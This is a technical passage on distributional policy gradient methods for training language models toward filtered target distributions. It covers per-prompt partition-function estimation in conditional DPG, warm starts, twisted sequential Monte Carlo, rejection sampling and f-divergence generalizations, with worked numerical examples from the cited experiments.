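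The baseline's large effect for a rare word probably came later in the run. Once the proposal often produces "amazing", the weight P/q of a passing text has shrunk from 1 to a small multiple of Z, so subtracting Zπ_θ/q changes the update considerably. GDC may have stalled because its updates stayed noisy at that stage, and small batches average out less of the noise. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

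They measured the variance directly on the "amazing" task and the task with half women, with three random seeds each. GDC++ had a lower gradient variance and a lower variance of the advantage on both. However, these measurements come from separate training runs, and the GDC++ policy was also getting closer to the target, which by itself reduces the variance. Isolating the effect of the baseline would require calculating the gradient with and without it for the same policy and samples.

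The third quantity they tracked was the mean absolute advantage. Unlike the average pseudo-reward, it shows whether training is working, because it equals 2Z times the total variation distance between the policy and the target. For the partly trained toy policy, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.08. It fell during training in both tasks.

Go and colleagues later tested the baseline on the "amazing" task with several divergences. It improved the results, most of all with the reverse KL. Large batches reduced the variance of training with the forward KL, but the forward KL still did worse than the other divergences, so variance may not have been its only problem.

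## Fitting one policy to a different target for each prompt

A translation model should produce different output for each sentence it receives, so it needs a separate target distribution for each one. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extends DPG to this case with conditional DPG (CDPG), which trains a single policy on many targets. Each target has its own partition function, which CDPG has to estimate.

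### The average over prompts

Let c be a prompt, such as an English sentence to translate. The base model gives an output x the probability a(x|c), and the filter b(x, c) may depend on both the prompt and the output. The target for this prompt is

P_c(x) = a(x|c) b(x, c)

The partition function Z_c of P_c is the base model's acceptance rate on prompt c, and p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c is the normalized target. If no output can pass, Z_c is zero and the prompt has no target. In one of the experiments below, a summary passes only if it mentions at least four people, places or other named entities from the article, so an article that names only three has no passing summary.

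Training a separate policy for each prompt would be impractical, and it would not help with prompts that appear only after training. CDPG instead minimizes the average forward KL over prompts:

Σ_c τ(c) D_KL( p_c, π_θ(·|c) )

where τ(c) is the probability of drawing prompt c. The derivation for a single target carries over to each term. With the policy as the proposal, the gradient is

−Σ_c τ(c) Σ_x π_θ(x|c) · [ P_c(x) / (Z_c π_θ(x|c)) ] · ∇log π_θ(x|c)

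### Why Z_c has to stay in the update

The learning rate can absorb 1/Z only if it is the same for every update. Here 1/Z_c differs from prompt to prompt, and leaving it out gives the gradient of a different loss:

Σ_c τ(c) Z_c CE( p_c, π_θ(·|c) )

Without division by Z_c, each prompt counts in proportion to its acceptance rate. Suppose the base model passes the filter half the time on an easy prompt (Z_c = 0.5) and once in 200 tries on a hard one (Z_c = 0.005). At the start of training, the policy is still the base model, so every passing text has the weight P_c/π_θ = 1. A thousand samples for each prompt contain about 500 passing texts for the easy prompt and five for the hard one, so the easy prompt counts 100 times as much. Dividing by Z_c raises the weights to 2 and 200, which gives each prompt a total weight of about 1,000.

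Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same imbalance if it draws equally many texts for each prompt and trains on all that pass.

If the policy were flexible enough to match every target, both losses would have the same optimum, because multiplying a prompt's cross-entropy by a positive number doesn't move its minimum away from π_θ = p_c. The weighting matters because training stops after a limited number of updates and all prompts share the same parameters. An update that improves the fit on easy prompts can worsen it on hard ones, and a loss that gives hard prompts little weight barely penalizes this.

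### The algorithm

The policy starts as the base model. Each round of CDPG then has these steps:

1. Draw N prompts.
2. For each prompt, draw M texts from the current policy.
3. Average P_c(x)/π_θ(x|c) over the M texts. This gives the estimate Ẑ_c.
4. Put every text into a buffer with its prompt and Ẑ_c, and shuffle the buffer.
5. Go through the buffer and change θ by α · [ 1/(Ẑ_c + ε) ] · [ P_c(x)/π_θ(x|c) ] · ∇log π_θ(x|c).

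The small constant ε prevents division by zero when none of a prompt's texts pass. Those texts have zero weight, so the prompt leaves θ unchanged. If ε is not much smaller than Z_c, it also reduces the prompt's influence. Once the policy is close to its target, Ẑ_c is close to Z_c, and an ε of 0.0001 reduces the weight of a prompt with Z_c = 0.005 by about 2 percent and the weight of a prompt with Z_c = 0.00001 by about 91 percent.

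Shuffling keeps consecutive updates from all using the same prompt. Korbak and colleagues used 32 prompts per round, with 32 texts per prompt for one model and 64 for the other. The batch sizes they report, 1,024 and 2,048, equal the whole buffer, which suggests that each round made only one update. In that case, the order would not have mattered.

CDPG samples from the current policy and keeps no frozen proposal, unlike KL-adaptive DPG. It also has no explicit baseline.

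### How far an estimated Z_c restores hard prompts

At the start of training, Ẑ_c is simply the share of a prompt's M texts that pass. If k of them pass, each passing text has the normalized weight M/k, and the average weight over all M texts is exactly 1. If none pass, the average is 0. The expected average weight is therefore the probability that at least one text passes:

1 − (1 − Z_c)^M

With 16 texts, the hard prompt yields no passing text about 92 percent of the time, so its expected weight is only about 0.08.

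| Treatment of Z_c | Easy prompt (0.5) | Hard prompt (0.005) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Estimated from 16 texts | 1.00 | 0.077 | 13 |
| Estimated from 64 texts | 1.00 | 0.274 | 3.6 |
| Known exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At this stage, the average update for the hard prompt is too small, but it has the right direction because texts that pass the filter are exact samples from p_c. Normalization therefore equalizes the weights of all prompts for which at least one of the M texts usually passes. For prompts with Z_c far below 1/M, the expected weight is about M · Z_c, so these prompts still count in proportion to their acceptance rates. With 16 texts, a prompt with Z_c = 0.0005 counts about a tenth as much as one with Z_c = 0.005.

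Knowing Z_c exactly would remove this bias but add noise. The hard prompt would still produce a passing text in only one in 13 groups of 16, and that text would have a weight of 200. This would raise the group's average weight to 12.5, so the group would move the policy 12.5 times as far as a typical group from the easy prompt. With an estimated Z_c, the average can't exceed 1. Self-normalized weights have the same trade-off between bias and noise, because dividing by Ẑ_c is self-normalization within one prompt.

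The bias also shrinks during training, because the chance of sampling a passing text depends on the policy's acceptance rate rather than the base model's. The prompts share parameters, so what the policy learns on easy prompts can raise its acceptance rate on hard ones. Once 20 percent of the policy's texts for the hard prompt pass, a sample of 16 includes at least one passing text 97 percent of the time. When the policy matches p_c, P_c(x)/π_θ(x|c) equals Z_c for every sampled text, so one text is enough to compute Z_c exactly.

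The policy may not get that far on prompts that start out hard. The experiments ran for 1,000 rounds with 5,000 training prompts, so each prompt came up about six times. With 32 texts sampled each time, that is roughly 200 texts per prompt. If the policy's acceptance rate on the hard prompt stayed at 0.005, it would have a 36 percent chance of producing no passing text in the entire run.

### Translation, summaries and Python functions

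Korbak and colleagues tested CDPG on four requirements. For translation and summarization they used T5-small, a 2019 Google model with roughly 60 million parameters. For code they used GPT-Neo-125M, an open model from 2021. They trained the policies without reference outputs and evaluated them on 5,000 new prompts per task. A training run took about five days on two GPUs.

In translation from English to French, every number word from "one" to "nine" in the source had to appear as a digit in the translation. T5-small normally writes "deux" for "two", and only 0.6 percent of its translations met this constraint. CDPG raised this to about 70 percent and nearly halved the estimated forward KL. The translations overlapped with human references almost as much as before, although the references rarely meet the constraint.

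REINFORCE also satisfied this filter, but it did so by adding strings of digits that ruined its translations. A reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty stayed close to the base model and hardly improved, probably because texts that passed the filter were too rare to give it much reward.

One test sentence, about Turkey, uses "one" as a pronoun, so a good French translation contains no "1", but the filter still requires it. The CDPG policy translated the sentence normally and failed the filter, while the REINFORCE policy passed by producing a long run of digits. Prompts like this must have had a tiny Z_c in training and contributed very little. That did no harm in this case, because the filter was wrong to require a "1".

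For summaries of news articles, the filter required at least four named entities, all of them present in the article. After training with CDPG, the summaries contained more entities, and a larger share of them came from the source. The summaries also matched human-written ones more closely, even though CDPG did not use any. Korbak and colleagues think this is because the base model had mentioned too few correct entities. Their filter does not check what a summary claims about an entity, so a false summary can still pass. REINFORCE produced many more entities, but many were irrelevant or invented.

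In the code tasks, GPT-Neo had to write the body of a Python function given its name and arguments. CDPG raised the share of functions that compiled from about 40 to about 65 percent. Compiling only shows that the syntax is valid, because Python doesn't run a function's body when it reads the definition. The other code filter required a function to have no violations of PEP8, the official Python style guide. The base model averaged four violations per function. CDPG lowered this average and also made more functions compile, because many style violations are also syntax errors.

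CDPG generated functions close in length and complexity to the base model's. REINFORCE generated shorter ones, which have fewer places for mistakes, and the KL-penalized method generated long, simple and repetitive ones. On all four tasks, CDPG also preserved the base model's use of rare tokens better than either reinforcement learning method.

### What happened with a constant Z

Korbak and colleagues tested whether Z_c matters in practice by replacing it with a single running average over all prompts. They used the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates by their recent size, so the value of this average should have had little effect. The comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of how prompts are weighted relative to one another.

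The version with a constant Z did worst where passing outputs were rare or Z_c varied most. CDPG beat it by a wide margin on translation. On summarization, the constant-Z version was worse than CDPG on every measure, and its estimated forward KL began to rise again after about 500 of the 1,000 rounds. The two performed much more similarly on code, especially for compilability.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference to how much Z_c varies. They found that its standard deviation, divided by its mean, was lower for both code filters than for summarization, so a constant approximates Z_c better for code. Compilability also limits how much Z_c can vary, because Z_c averages about 0.4 there and can't exceed 1. Its standard deviation is therefore at most 1.2 times its mean, compared with a limit of about 13 times for the translation filter, where Z_c averages 0.006.

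This explanation fits the results, but they are averaged over easy and hard prompts together. If the explanation is right, most of the constant's disadvantage should come from the hard prompts.

The rise in the estimated forward KL is weaker evidence than it seems. In the estimation procedure that Korbak and colleagues describe, a prompt whose sampled texts all fail adds zero to the average, just like a prompt that the policy matches perfectly. For the hard prompt and the base model, the true forward KL is log 200, about 5.3, but an estimate from 32 texts averages only about 0.5. The estimate can therefore rise when a policy improves by starting to produce passing texts for hard prompts. This may not have happened here, since the constant-Z policy also did worse on the other measures. The same flaw may also make the reported halving on translation understate the gain, because the base model's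 translations almost always failed.

### Measuring acceptance rates beforehand

Z_c is the base model's acceptance rate, so one can also measure it before training by sampling from the base model, and the result stays valid throughout training.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues tried this for their theorem prover, whose prompts are mathematical statements and whose filter is a proof checker. In their main runs, they estimated Z_c during training from four attempted proofs per statement and never let the estimate fall below 0.0001. In a separate experiment, they estimated it beforehand from 128 base-model attempts per statement. This showed no clear advantage, so they kept the four-attempt method, which takes less compute.

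Training used 512 attempts per step for 200 steps, or about 100,000 in total. Measuring the acceptance rate on all 9,800 training statements takes about 1.25 million attempts, about 12 times as many as training used.

Better estimates of Z_c may have made no difference because they don't add correct proofs to the training batches. With four attempts, the model proves a statement with Z_c = 0.005 only 2 percent of the time. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues also capped the pseudo-reward at 10, which would remove most of the weight of 200 that an accurate Z_c gives such a proof. Even 128 attempts are too few to estimate Z_c reliably for a statement this hard, since all of them fail 53 percent of the time. The estimate is then set to the minimum of 0.0001, which is 50 times too low. These problems don't affect most statements, because the base model proves more than half of them on a typical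 attempt.

Averaging each prompt's estimates over all its visits, as KL-adaptive DPG does for its single Z, would reduce the noise in Ẑ_c without extra sampling. In the T5 experiments, the final estimates would then have used about 200 texts instead of 32. However, the policy would still learn nothing from a visit without passing texts.

### Learning Z_c with a network

A network could also predict the partition function from the prompt, which would let it use what it has learned on similar prompts. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, did this for reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their target multiplies the base model by an exponential of the reward. A small three-layer network takes the average of the language model's internal vectors for the prompt and outputs log Z_φ(c), where φ stands for the network's parameters. In its basic form, the loss for one sampled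 text is

( log Z_φ(c) + log π_θ(x|c) − log P_c(x) )²

The expression in parentheses is zero for every text when the policy equals p_c and the network outputs the true log Z_c. Training adjusts θ and φ together to bring the expression to zero. The loss comes from generative flow networks, a family of methods for sampling objects with probability proportional to a reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the loss's average gradient corresponds to that of the reverse KL. The loss does not work with a plain filter, because log P_c(x) is minus infinity for any text that fails the filter.

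Z_c has a different role in this loss than in CDPG. The gradient with respect to θ is

2 · [ log Z_φ(c) + log π_θ(x|c) − log P_c(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x|c)

The term log Z_φ(c) is the same for all texts that answer one prompt, so it acts as a baseline, and its contribution to the update averages to zero when the texts come from the current policy. An error in it therefore adds noise but doesn't change the average update. In CDPG, by contrast, overestimating Z_c by a factor of ten cuts the prompt's weight in the update to a tenth. The full version of FlowRL divides log-probabilities by the length of the text and reuses samples from slightly older policies, so the contribution of log Z_φ(c) averages only approximately to zero.

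Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that the learned network contributed little. Average accuracy was 35.61 percent with the network and 36.19 percent when they replaced its output with random numbers. One would expect roughly this result from a baseline, provided that the extra noise is tolerable. They argue that the network can't learn much because it starts from random parameters and trains for only a few hundred updates, whereas the policy starts from a well-trained model.

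They also attribute instability to the network. The gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps in a public log of FlowRL training, but stayed below 6.2 with their own method and with GRPO. This comparison is less convincing than the one with random numbers because their method also clips unusually large errors, which could explain some of the difference.

Liu and colleagues replace the network with the average of log P_c(x) − log π(x|c) over the texts already sampled for the prompt. The expected value of this average is log Z_c minus the reverse KL between the policy and p_c, so the estimate is too low until the policy matches the target. This does little harm to a baseline because the error is the same for every text in the group. The same error would matter in CDPG, which divides by Z_c.

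### Normalizing within a group of answers

Another option is to define the target only over the M answers sampled for a prompt. The normalizing constant is then a sum of M terms, which can be computed exactly. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Suppose the current policy has produced M answers with rewards R₁ to R_M. The target share of answer j is

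w_j = exp(R_j/T) / Σ_i exp(R_i/T)

where the temperature T sets how strongly the target favors high rewards. The policy's own share of answer j, u_j, is the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability when sampled, divided by the sum of these ratios over the group. All the shares start at 1/M. Minimizing the forward KL from the target shares to the policy's shares gives the update

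θ ← θ + α Σ_j (w_j − u_j) ∇log π_θ(x_j|c)

The coefficients sum to zero, and each lies between −1 and 1, so no answer can cause a very large update. The coefficients approach zero as the policy's shares approach the target shares.

For example, suppose one of 16 answers is correct, with reward 1, and the others are wrong, with reward 0. The correct answer starts with a share of 6 percent. At T = 1, its target share is 15 percent. Qu and colleagues also try setting T to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO implicitly does. Here that is 0.24, which raises the target share to 81 percent.

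As T approaches zero, the target assigns probability 1/k to each of the k correct answers. The coefficients at the start of an update are then 1/k − 1/M for a correct answer and −1/M for a wrong one. When at least one answer is correct, subtracting a baseline of 1 from the normalized weights in the first CDPG round gives the same coefficients. Estimating Z_c from a group is therefore closely related to normalizing a target within the group.

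CDPG and Listwise Policy Optimization differ once the policy has moved away from the base model. CDPG weights each text by P_c(x)/π_θ(x|c), which includes the base model's probability and so corrects the proportions of passing texts. Listwise Policy Optimization builds each new target from the current policy, so a correct answer that has become too rare gets no extra weight when it appears. This would not matter with unlimited answers and exact updates. Qu and colleagues show that the policy after t rounds would then be proportional to the initial model times exp(tR/T), which approaches p_c as t grows if the reward is yes-or-no. But real groups are small, so a policy can lose some correct answers by chance, and later targets do not restore them.

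An ablation supports coupling the answers in a group. Qu and colleagues kept the target shares w_j but trained on each answer separately, without subtracting u_j. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell sharply for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Without the subtraction, training pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, even wrong ones, because the target gives each some weight. If all 16 answers are wrong, each gets a weight of 1/16. These updates cancel on average but add noise, much as in DPG without a baseline.

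The complete method had higher average accuracy than the matching policy-gradient method in 13 of 15 comparisons, and higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, in all 15. Qu and colleagues varied the group size from 2 to 32 on an arithmetic puzzle and found the largest gains with small groups. But when all the answers in a group fail, the target shares are equal and the update is zero. This happens 92 percent of the time for a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.005 and 16 answers.

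## Rare requirements, remaining violations and what the model can represent

A DPG policy's acceptance rate can stop rising for three reasons, which produce the same flat curve but need different remedies. The batches may contain no passing texts, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The policy may be so close to the target that the forward KL hardly penalizes the remaining failures. Or the target may depend on a calculation that the network cannot carry out.

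### Batches in which nothing passes

If the base model passes the filter with probability Z, a batch of N texts contains no passing text with probability (1 − Z)^N. For Z = 0.00001 and N = 2,048, this probability is about 98 percent. A full round of KL-adaptive DPG, with 20,480 draws, contains no passing text 81 percent of the time.

When every sampled text has zero weight, θ does not change. The proposal also stays the same, because the test for replacing it compares two sums that are both zero. An adaptive proposal therefore speeds up learning only after a sampled text has nonzero weight. It takes about 3/Z draws, or 300,000 here, to have a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one passing text, and the update then shifts the policy toward that text's particular wording.

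This failure is easy to recognize by counting the passing texts in each batch.

### Starting from a prompted model

A model that follows instructions can often produce a rare feature on request. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use this for what they call a warm start:

1. Give the base model a prompt such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" and draw 10,000 texts.
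2. Keep the texts that pass the filter, and fine-tune the policy on them without the prompt.
3. Continue with on-policy DPG toward the usual target a(x)b(x), where a(x) is the base model without the prompt.

After the second step, the policy's texts often pass, but some kinds of passing text are too common and others too rare. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start of a text and to write without a specific topic. The importance weights in the third step correct this. Kim and colleagues measured how much the passing texts repeated one another's four-word phrases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.193 for the prompted model, 0.067 for the policy trained with DPG and 0.057 for exact samples from the target.

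The first task used Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and texts of 30 tokens. With 800,000 training samples in total, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416. The warm start did better than ordinary DPG throughout training. In a second task, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories had to continue a bleak opening and finish with a very positive sentence. The acceptance rate on this task rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

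Neither task had a true cold start. At a rate of 0.0023, the smallest batches Kim and colleagues tried (2,000 texts) would initially contain four or five passing texts on average, and only about one batch in 100 would contain none. The results are good evidence that a warm start shortens a slow beginning, but they don't show what happens at Z = 0.00001. The method also depends on how well the base model follows the prompt. Prompting raised GPT-2's acceptance rate less than Gemma's, which Kim and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's smaller size.

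A warm start is also risky because the prompted texts may leave out part of the target. The fine-tuned policy may then rarely produce that part, giving on-policy DPG few chances to restore it. An alternative to the equal-weight fine-tuning is to use the prompted model as the proposal q and weight each text by P(x)/q(x). The proportions would then be right on average from the first update, but the weights could be very uneven, reducing the effective sample size.

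### Easier targets and unfinished texts

Another remedy is to train on easier targets first. Khalifa and colleagues' argument for adding requirements one at a time, described earlier, also applies to a single requirement that can be met by degrees. Suppose a filter requires a classifier score that only one base-model text in 100,000 reaches. We could set five rising thresholds, ending at that score, so that a tenth of base-model texts pass the first and a tenth of the texts that pass each threshold also pass the next. If the policy matched each target before moving on, 1,000 draws per stage, or 5,000 in all, would give about 100 passing texts at each stage. Sampling from the base model alone would take about ten million draws to get 100 texts that pass the final threshold. A real policy only approximates each target, so the saving would be smaller.

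The easier target must reward something the model already generates. Replacing the filter with the softer target a(x)exp(λb(x)) does not help in a cold start, because every weight is 1 in a batch with no passing texts.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo applies the same idea to unfinished texts. It relies on a *twist function* ψ, which scores the beginning of a text. For a filter target, the ideal ψ is the probability that the base model's continuation will pass. In the toy case from the first section, a text that begins with u passes with probability 0.09/0.79, or 0.114, and a text that begins with v passes with probability 0.01/0.21, or 0.048. The algorithm runs many texts side by side. After each new token x_t it gives each text the weight

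[ a(x_t | prefix) / q(x_t | prefix) ] · ψ(prefix with x_t) / ψ(prefix)

and then resamples, copying texts with high weights and dropping texts with low ones. If the base model is the proposal, a thousand toy texts begin with about 790 u's and 210 v's. Their total weights are in the ratio 90 to 10, so after resampling about 900 begin with u and 100 with v. These are the target's proportions.

The twists can also guide the choice of token directly, through a *twist-induced proposal* that draws each token with probability proportional to a(token | prefix) · ψ(prefix with token). With ideal twists, this proposal would sample exactly from p. Computing them requires the intractable sum over continuations, so a network has to learn an approximation.

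Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier considered toxic with more than 99 percent confidence, and finding one by sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found none. Adding resampling with learned twists eventually gave nearly exact samples with the same proposal, and the twist-induced proposal needed far fewer texts per run. Learning the twists also requires high-scoring texts, so this method can have a cold-start problem too. Zhao and colleagues dealt with the shortage by training on weighted samples that only approximated the target.

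The twist-induced proposal gives every text a known probability, so DPG could use it as q. Zhao and colleagues instead compared it with policies trained with DPG.

### DPG against learned twists

The comparison covered three tasks. In the first, the children's story model again had to write toxic stories, but the target multiplied the base model's probability by the classifier's probability of toxicity instead of applying a strict threshold. Zhao and colleagues note that this gives a smoother learning signal. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. In the third, the story model filled in 15 missing tokens to lead to a given ten-token ending.

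The table gives the KL divergence between each method's output and the target, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO minimizes the reverse KL here. Contrastive learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, and the older SIXO are two ways to learn twists.

| Task and divergence | DPG | Contrastive twists | SIXO twists | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, forward KL | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
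| Toxic stories, reverse KL | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| One-star reviews, forward KL | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| One-star reviews, reverse KL | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Infilling, forward KL | 4.90 | 8.87 | 7.43 | 14.07 |
| Infilling, reverse KL | 13.27 | 23.93 | 20.34 | 19.37 |

DPG was close to the contrastive twists on toxic stories, somewhat worse on reviews and clearly best on infilling. It also beat two other ways of learning twists on all six measures.

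Unlike the other tasks, infilling allows exact target samples to be drawn by ordinary sampling from the base model. The model generates 25 tokens, and the last ten become the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending. With these samples, DPG becomes supervised learning with equal weights, which avoids the problems of a cold start and uneven weights. The contrastive method still had to approximate part of its gradient. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available, and contrastive twists when they are not.

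These results provide little evidence about how DPG performs on rare requirements. The toxic-story target gave every text some weight, so no batch could consist only of zero-weight samples, and the comparison does not include the strict threshold.

### Why the forward KL tolerates violations

Once passing texts are common, the acceptance rate often levels off below 100 percent. The two parts of the forward KL described earlier, one for the acceptance rate and one for the proportions of the passing texts, explain much of this.

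To derive them, let s be the policy's acceptance rate, and let π_b(x) = π(x)b(x)/s be the distribution of its passing texts. Every text from p passes the filter, and for such a text π(x) = s · π_b(x). Therefore

D_KL(p, π) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / (s · π_b(x)) ) = −log s + D_KL(p, π_b)

Kim and colleagues prove this identity for the filter target. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the identity implies that D_KL(p, π) ≥ −log s. The two sides are equal when the policy produces its passing texts in the same proportions as p.

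| Acceptance rate s | Smallest possible forward KL (nats) | Average draws per passing text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046 | 5.38 | 217 |
| 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.01 |

The first row is GPT-2 small's rate for "amazing" in the supervised experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, where 4,600 of a million samples contained the word, though they give a lower frequency elsewhere. Raising the rate to 56 percent lowers the −log s term by 4.80 nats, and removing all the remaining violations lowers it by only 0.58 more. Over a text of 40 tokens, 0.58 nats is about 0.015 per token. Slight errors in the wording of the policy's passing texts can easily add more than that to the loss, so training puts little pressure on the policy to remove the violations first.

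In the toy case, a policy that produces C 99 percent of the time and D 1 percent of the time never violates the filter, but it produces D only a tenth as often as the target does, and its forward KL is 0.145. A policy that violates the filter 13 percent of the time but produces C and D in the right ratio has a slightly better (lower) forward KL of 0.139.

The pressure is weakest when the filter forbids something that is already rare. If one base-model text in 1,000 contains a forbidden word, the forward KL from the target to the base model is only 0.001. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on passing texts is inefficient here, because the model sees no examples of what to avoid. A baseline does not strengthen the pressure, because it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Other divergences can penalize violations more heavily.

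### Rejecting failures at generation time

If the filter can run while the model is in use, the simplest way to remove the remaining violations is to draw from the policy until a text passes. This takes 1/s draws per output on average. At s = 0.56, that is 1.8 draws, and about 2 percent of outputs take more than five.

The accepted texts follow π_b, which always satisfies the filter but equals p only if the policy generates passing texts in the right proportions. By the identity above, D_KL(p, π_b) can't exceed the policy's forward KL, D_KL(p, π), and the average number of draws per output can't exceed exp(D_KL(p, π)). Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, combines a trained policy with rejection in this way. For "amazing", they report a D_KL(p, π_b) of 0.633 with the warm-started policy. If the acceptance rate of 0.416 belongs to the same policy, its forward KL was about 1.51, which limits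 the average to at most 4.5 draws per output. The actual average was 2.4.

Rejection sampling from the base model takes 435 draws per text in this task, but gives exact samples. Training used 800,000 samples and saves about 432 draws per text, so if we count only sampling, it reduces total compute after about 1,850 texts. Someone who needs a few hundred texts might as well use rejection sampling.

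Forcing the word into the text takes less computation but distorts the distribution badly. Kim and colleagues tried a sampler that writes normally for 29 tokens and, if "amazing" has not appeared by then, makes it the thirtieth. Every text then contains the word, but the forward KL from the target to this sampler was 6.06, barely below the base model's log(1/0.0023), or 6.07. The sampler gives a text with a naturally placed "amazing" exactly the probability that the base model does, which is 435 times too low, and the rest of its output is texts with "amazing" added at the end.

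Khalifa and colleagues suggested correcting the remaining differences from p with Markov chain Monte Carlo, but left this for future work. This method produces a sequence of texts whose distribution gradually approaches p. Kim and colleagues tried one such algorithm, independent Metropolis–Hastings, which draws a candidate text and uses the importance weights to determine whether to move to it or repeat the previous text. Each move takes at least as much work as a complete run of rejection sampling, and the algorithm converged too slowly to be practical.

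When each prompt has its own target, the average acceptance rate can hide how many draws some prompts need. Suppose 90 percent of samples pass for half the prompts and 1 percent for the other half. The overall acceptance rate is 45.5 percent, which would correspond to 2.2 draws per output if every prompt had that rate. The true average is about 51, because the hard prompts take 100 draws each on average. A practical system therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback when it reaches that limit. Rejection also can't correct a faulty filter. With the digit filter for translation described earlier, the system would reject a good translation and keep sampling until it produced a bad one.

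### Targets that the network cannot match

Since a softmax policy never matches a filter target exactly, the useful question is how close it can get.

In a footnote, Khalifa and colleagues mention an extreme case, a filter based on a hash function, which maps each text to a fixed but random-looking number. Suppose a text passes if its number is even. The filter is quick to compute, and about half of all texts pass, so every batch contains many useful samples. But when many tokens remain, about half of the possible continuations pass whichever token comes next. The target's next-token probabilities are therefore almost the same as the base model's until the end of the text, where the policy would have to compute the hash of each possible ending.

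If the network can't compute the hash, the best it can do is stay close to the base model, with an acceptance rate of 50 percent and a forward KL of log 2, or 0.69. More training texts would not help, because the texts that pass have nothing in common that the network can detect. Rejection sampling still produces exact samples, with an average of two draws per text.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient autoregressive model can match certain targets. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In their proof, the base model writes a logical formula followed by a true-or-false value for each variable, and the filter checks whether the values satisfy the formula. A policy that matched this target would write only formulas that have a solution. We could therefore find out whether a given formula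 has a solution by computing the probability that the policy writes it and checking whether that probability is zero. This would take time polynomial in the formula's length, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

The theorem is a worst-case result about exact agreement on which texts are possible. It doesn't establish how large the error has to be, or whether any filter that people use is this hard.

### Too little data or too weak a model?

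Requiring the word "amazing" is much easier to satisfy than requiring a hash. The policy only has to track whether the word has appeared and make it more likely as the text runs out, though even this takes some precision. In exact samples of Kim and colleagues' 30-token texts, the word's position was fairly evenly spread. Suppose it were perfectly even, and suppose a policy matched the target in every other way but had no information about how many tokens were left. It could only give the word a constant probability at each step, at best 6.5 percent. About 14 percent of its texts would then end without the word, yet the forward KL would be just 0.31 nats. A transformer does receive information about position, so it can do better, but the forward KL provides only a modest incentive to learn this.

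This makes Khalifa and colleagues' supervised experiment on GPT-2 small hard to interpret. The validation loss was lowest when 56 percent of the model's texts contained "amazing". That could be due to a limit of the model or to having only 4,100 training texts.

Further training raised the share of texts containing the word, so the network can learn to include it more often. The experiment doesn't show whether it can do so while keeping the rest of its writing in the right proportions. The model may have begun to memorize its training texts before it had finished learning the general rule. The validation loss combines both effects, and eliminating the last violations would lower it by at most 0.58 nats per text, so a small amount of memorization is enough to outweigh that gain.

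Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, at least for Gemma-2B. Their supervised runs had the same sample budget as DPG, and at the base model's acceptance rate that budget yields about 1,840 passing texts. Supervised training stopped improving, while DPG reached a lower forward KL with the same network, so the network could represent a closer fit to the target than supervised training found. They attribute DPG's advantage to its growing supply of passing texts and to a proposal that moves closer to the target.

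For GPT-2 small the evidence is less clear. With the same model, GDC++ reached an acceptance rate of 69 percent for "amazing", above 56 percent. But its forward KL was 2.10 nats, and violations account for only 0.37 of that. The other 1.73 came from wrong proportions among the texts that meet the requirement, so GDC++ may have reached its higher acceptance rate by matching the target distribution less closely.

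Repeating the supervised experiment with ten times as many texts would test this directly. If the share at the lowest validation loss rose well above 56 percent, the small dataset was the cause. If the share barely changed as the dataset grew, the cause would more likely be the network or the way it was trained, and training a larger network on the same texts could help separate the two.

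## Changing the divergence and clipping the weights

The forward KL multiplies each text's gradient by p(x)/π_θ(x), which can be arbitrarily large for texts to which the policy gives too little probability. It also hardly penalizes violations of a filter once they are rare. Both properties come from the divergence rather than the target. Go and colleagues generalized DPG to minimize any of a large family of divergences, still using only samples from the policy.

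### One update for many divergences

An f-divergence is built from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the generator:

D_f(π_θ, p) = Σ p(x) f( π_θ(x)/p(x) )

The sum runs over the texts that p can produce. Every other text adds π_θ(x) · f′(∞), where f′(∞) is the limit of the slope f′(t) as t grows. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when π_θ equals p. All such divergences therefore have the same optimum if the network can represent p, but their optima may differ if it can't.

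Since p does not depend on θ, the chain rule gives each text's contribution to the gradient:

f′( π_θ(x)/p(x) ) ∇π_θ(x) = π_θ(x) · f′( π_θ(x)/p(x) ) · ∇log π_θ(x)

Texts with p(x) = 0 fit the same formula, with f′(∞) as the slope. Adding up the contributions gives an average over the policy's own samples, so the descent step for one sampled text is

θ ← θ + η · [ −f′( π_θ(x)/p(x) ) ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

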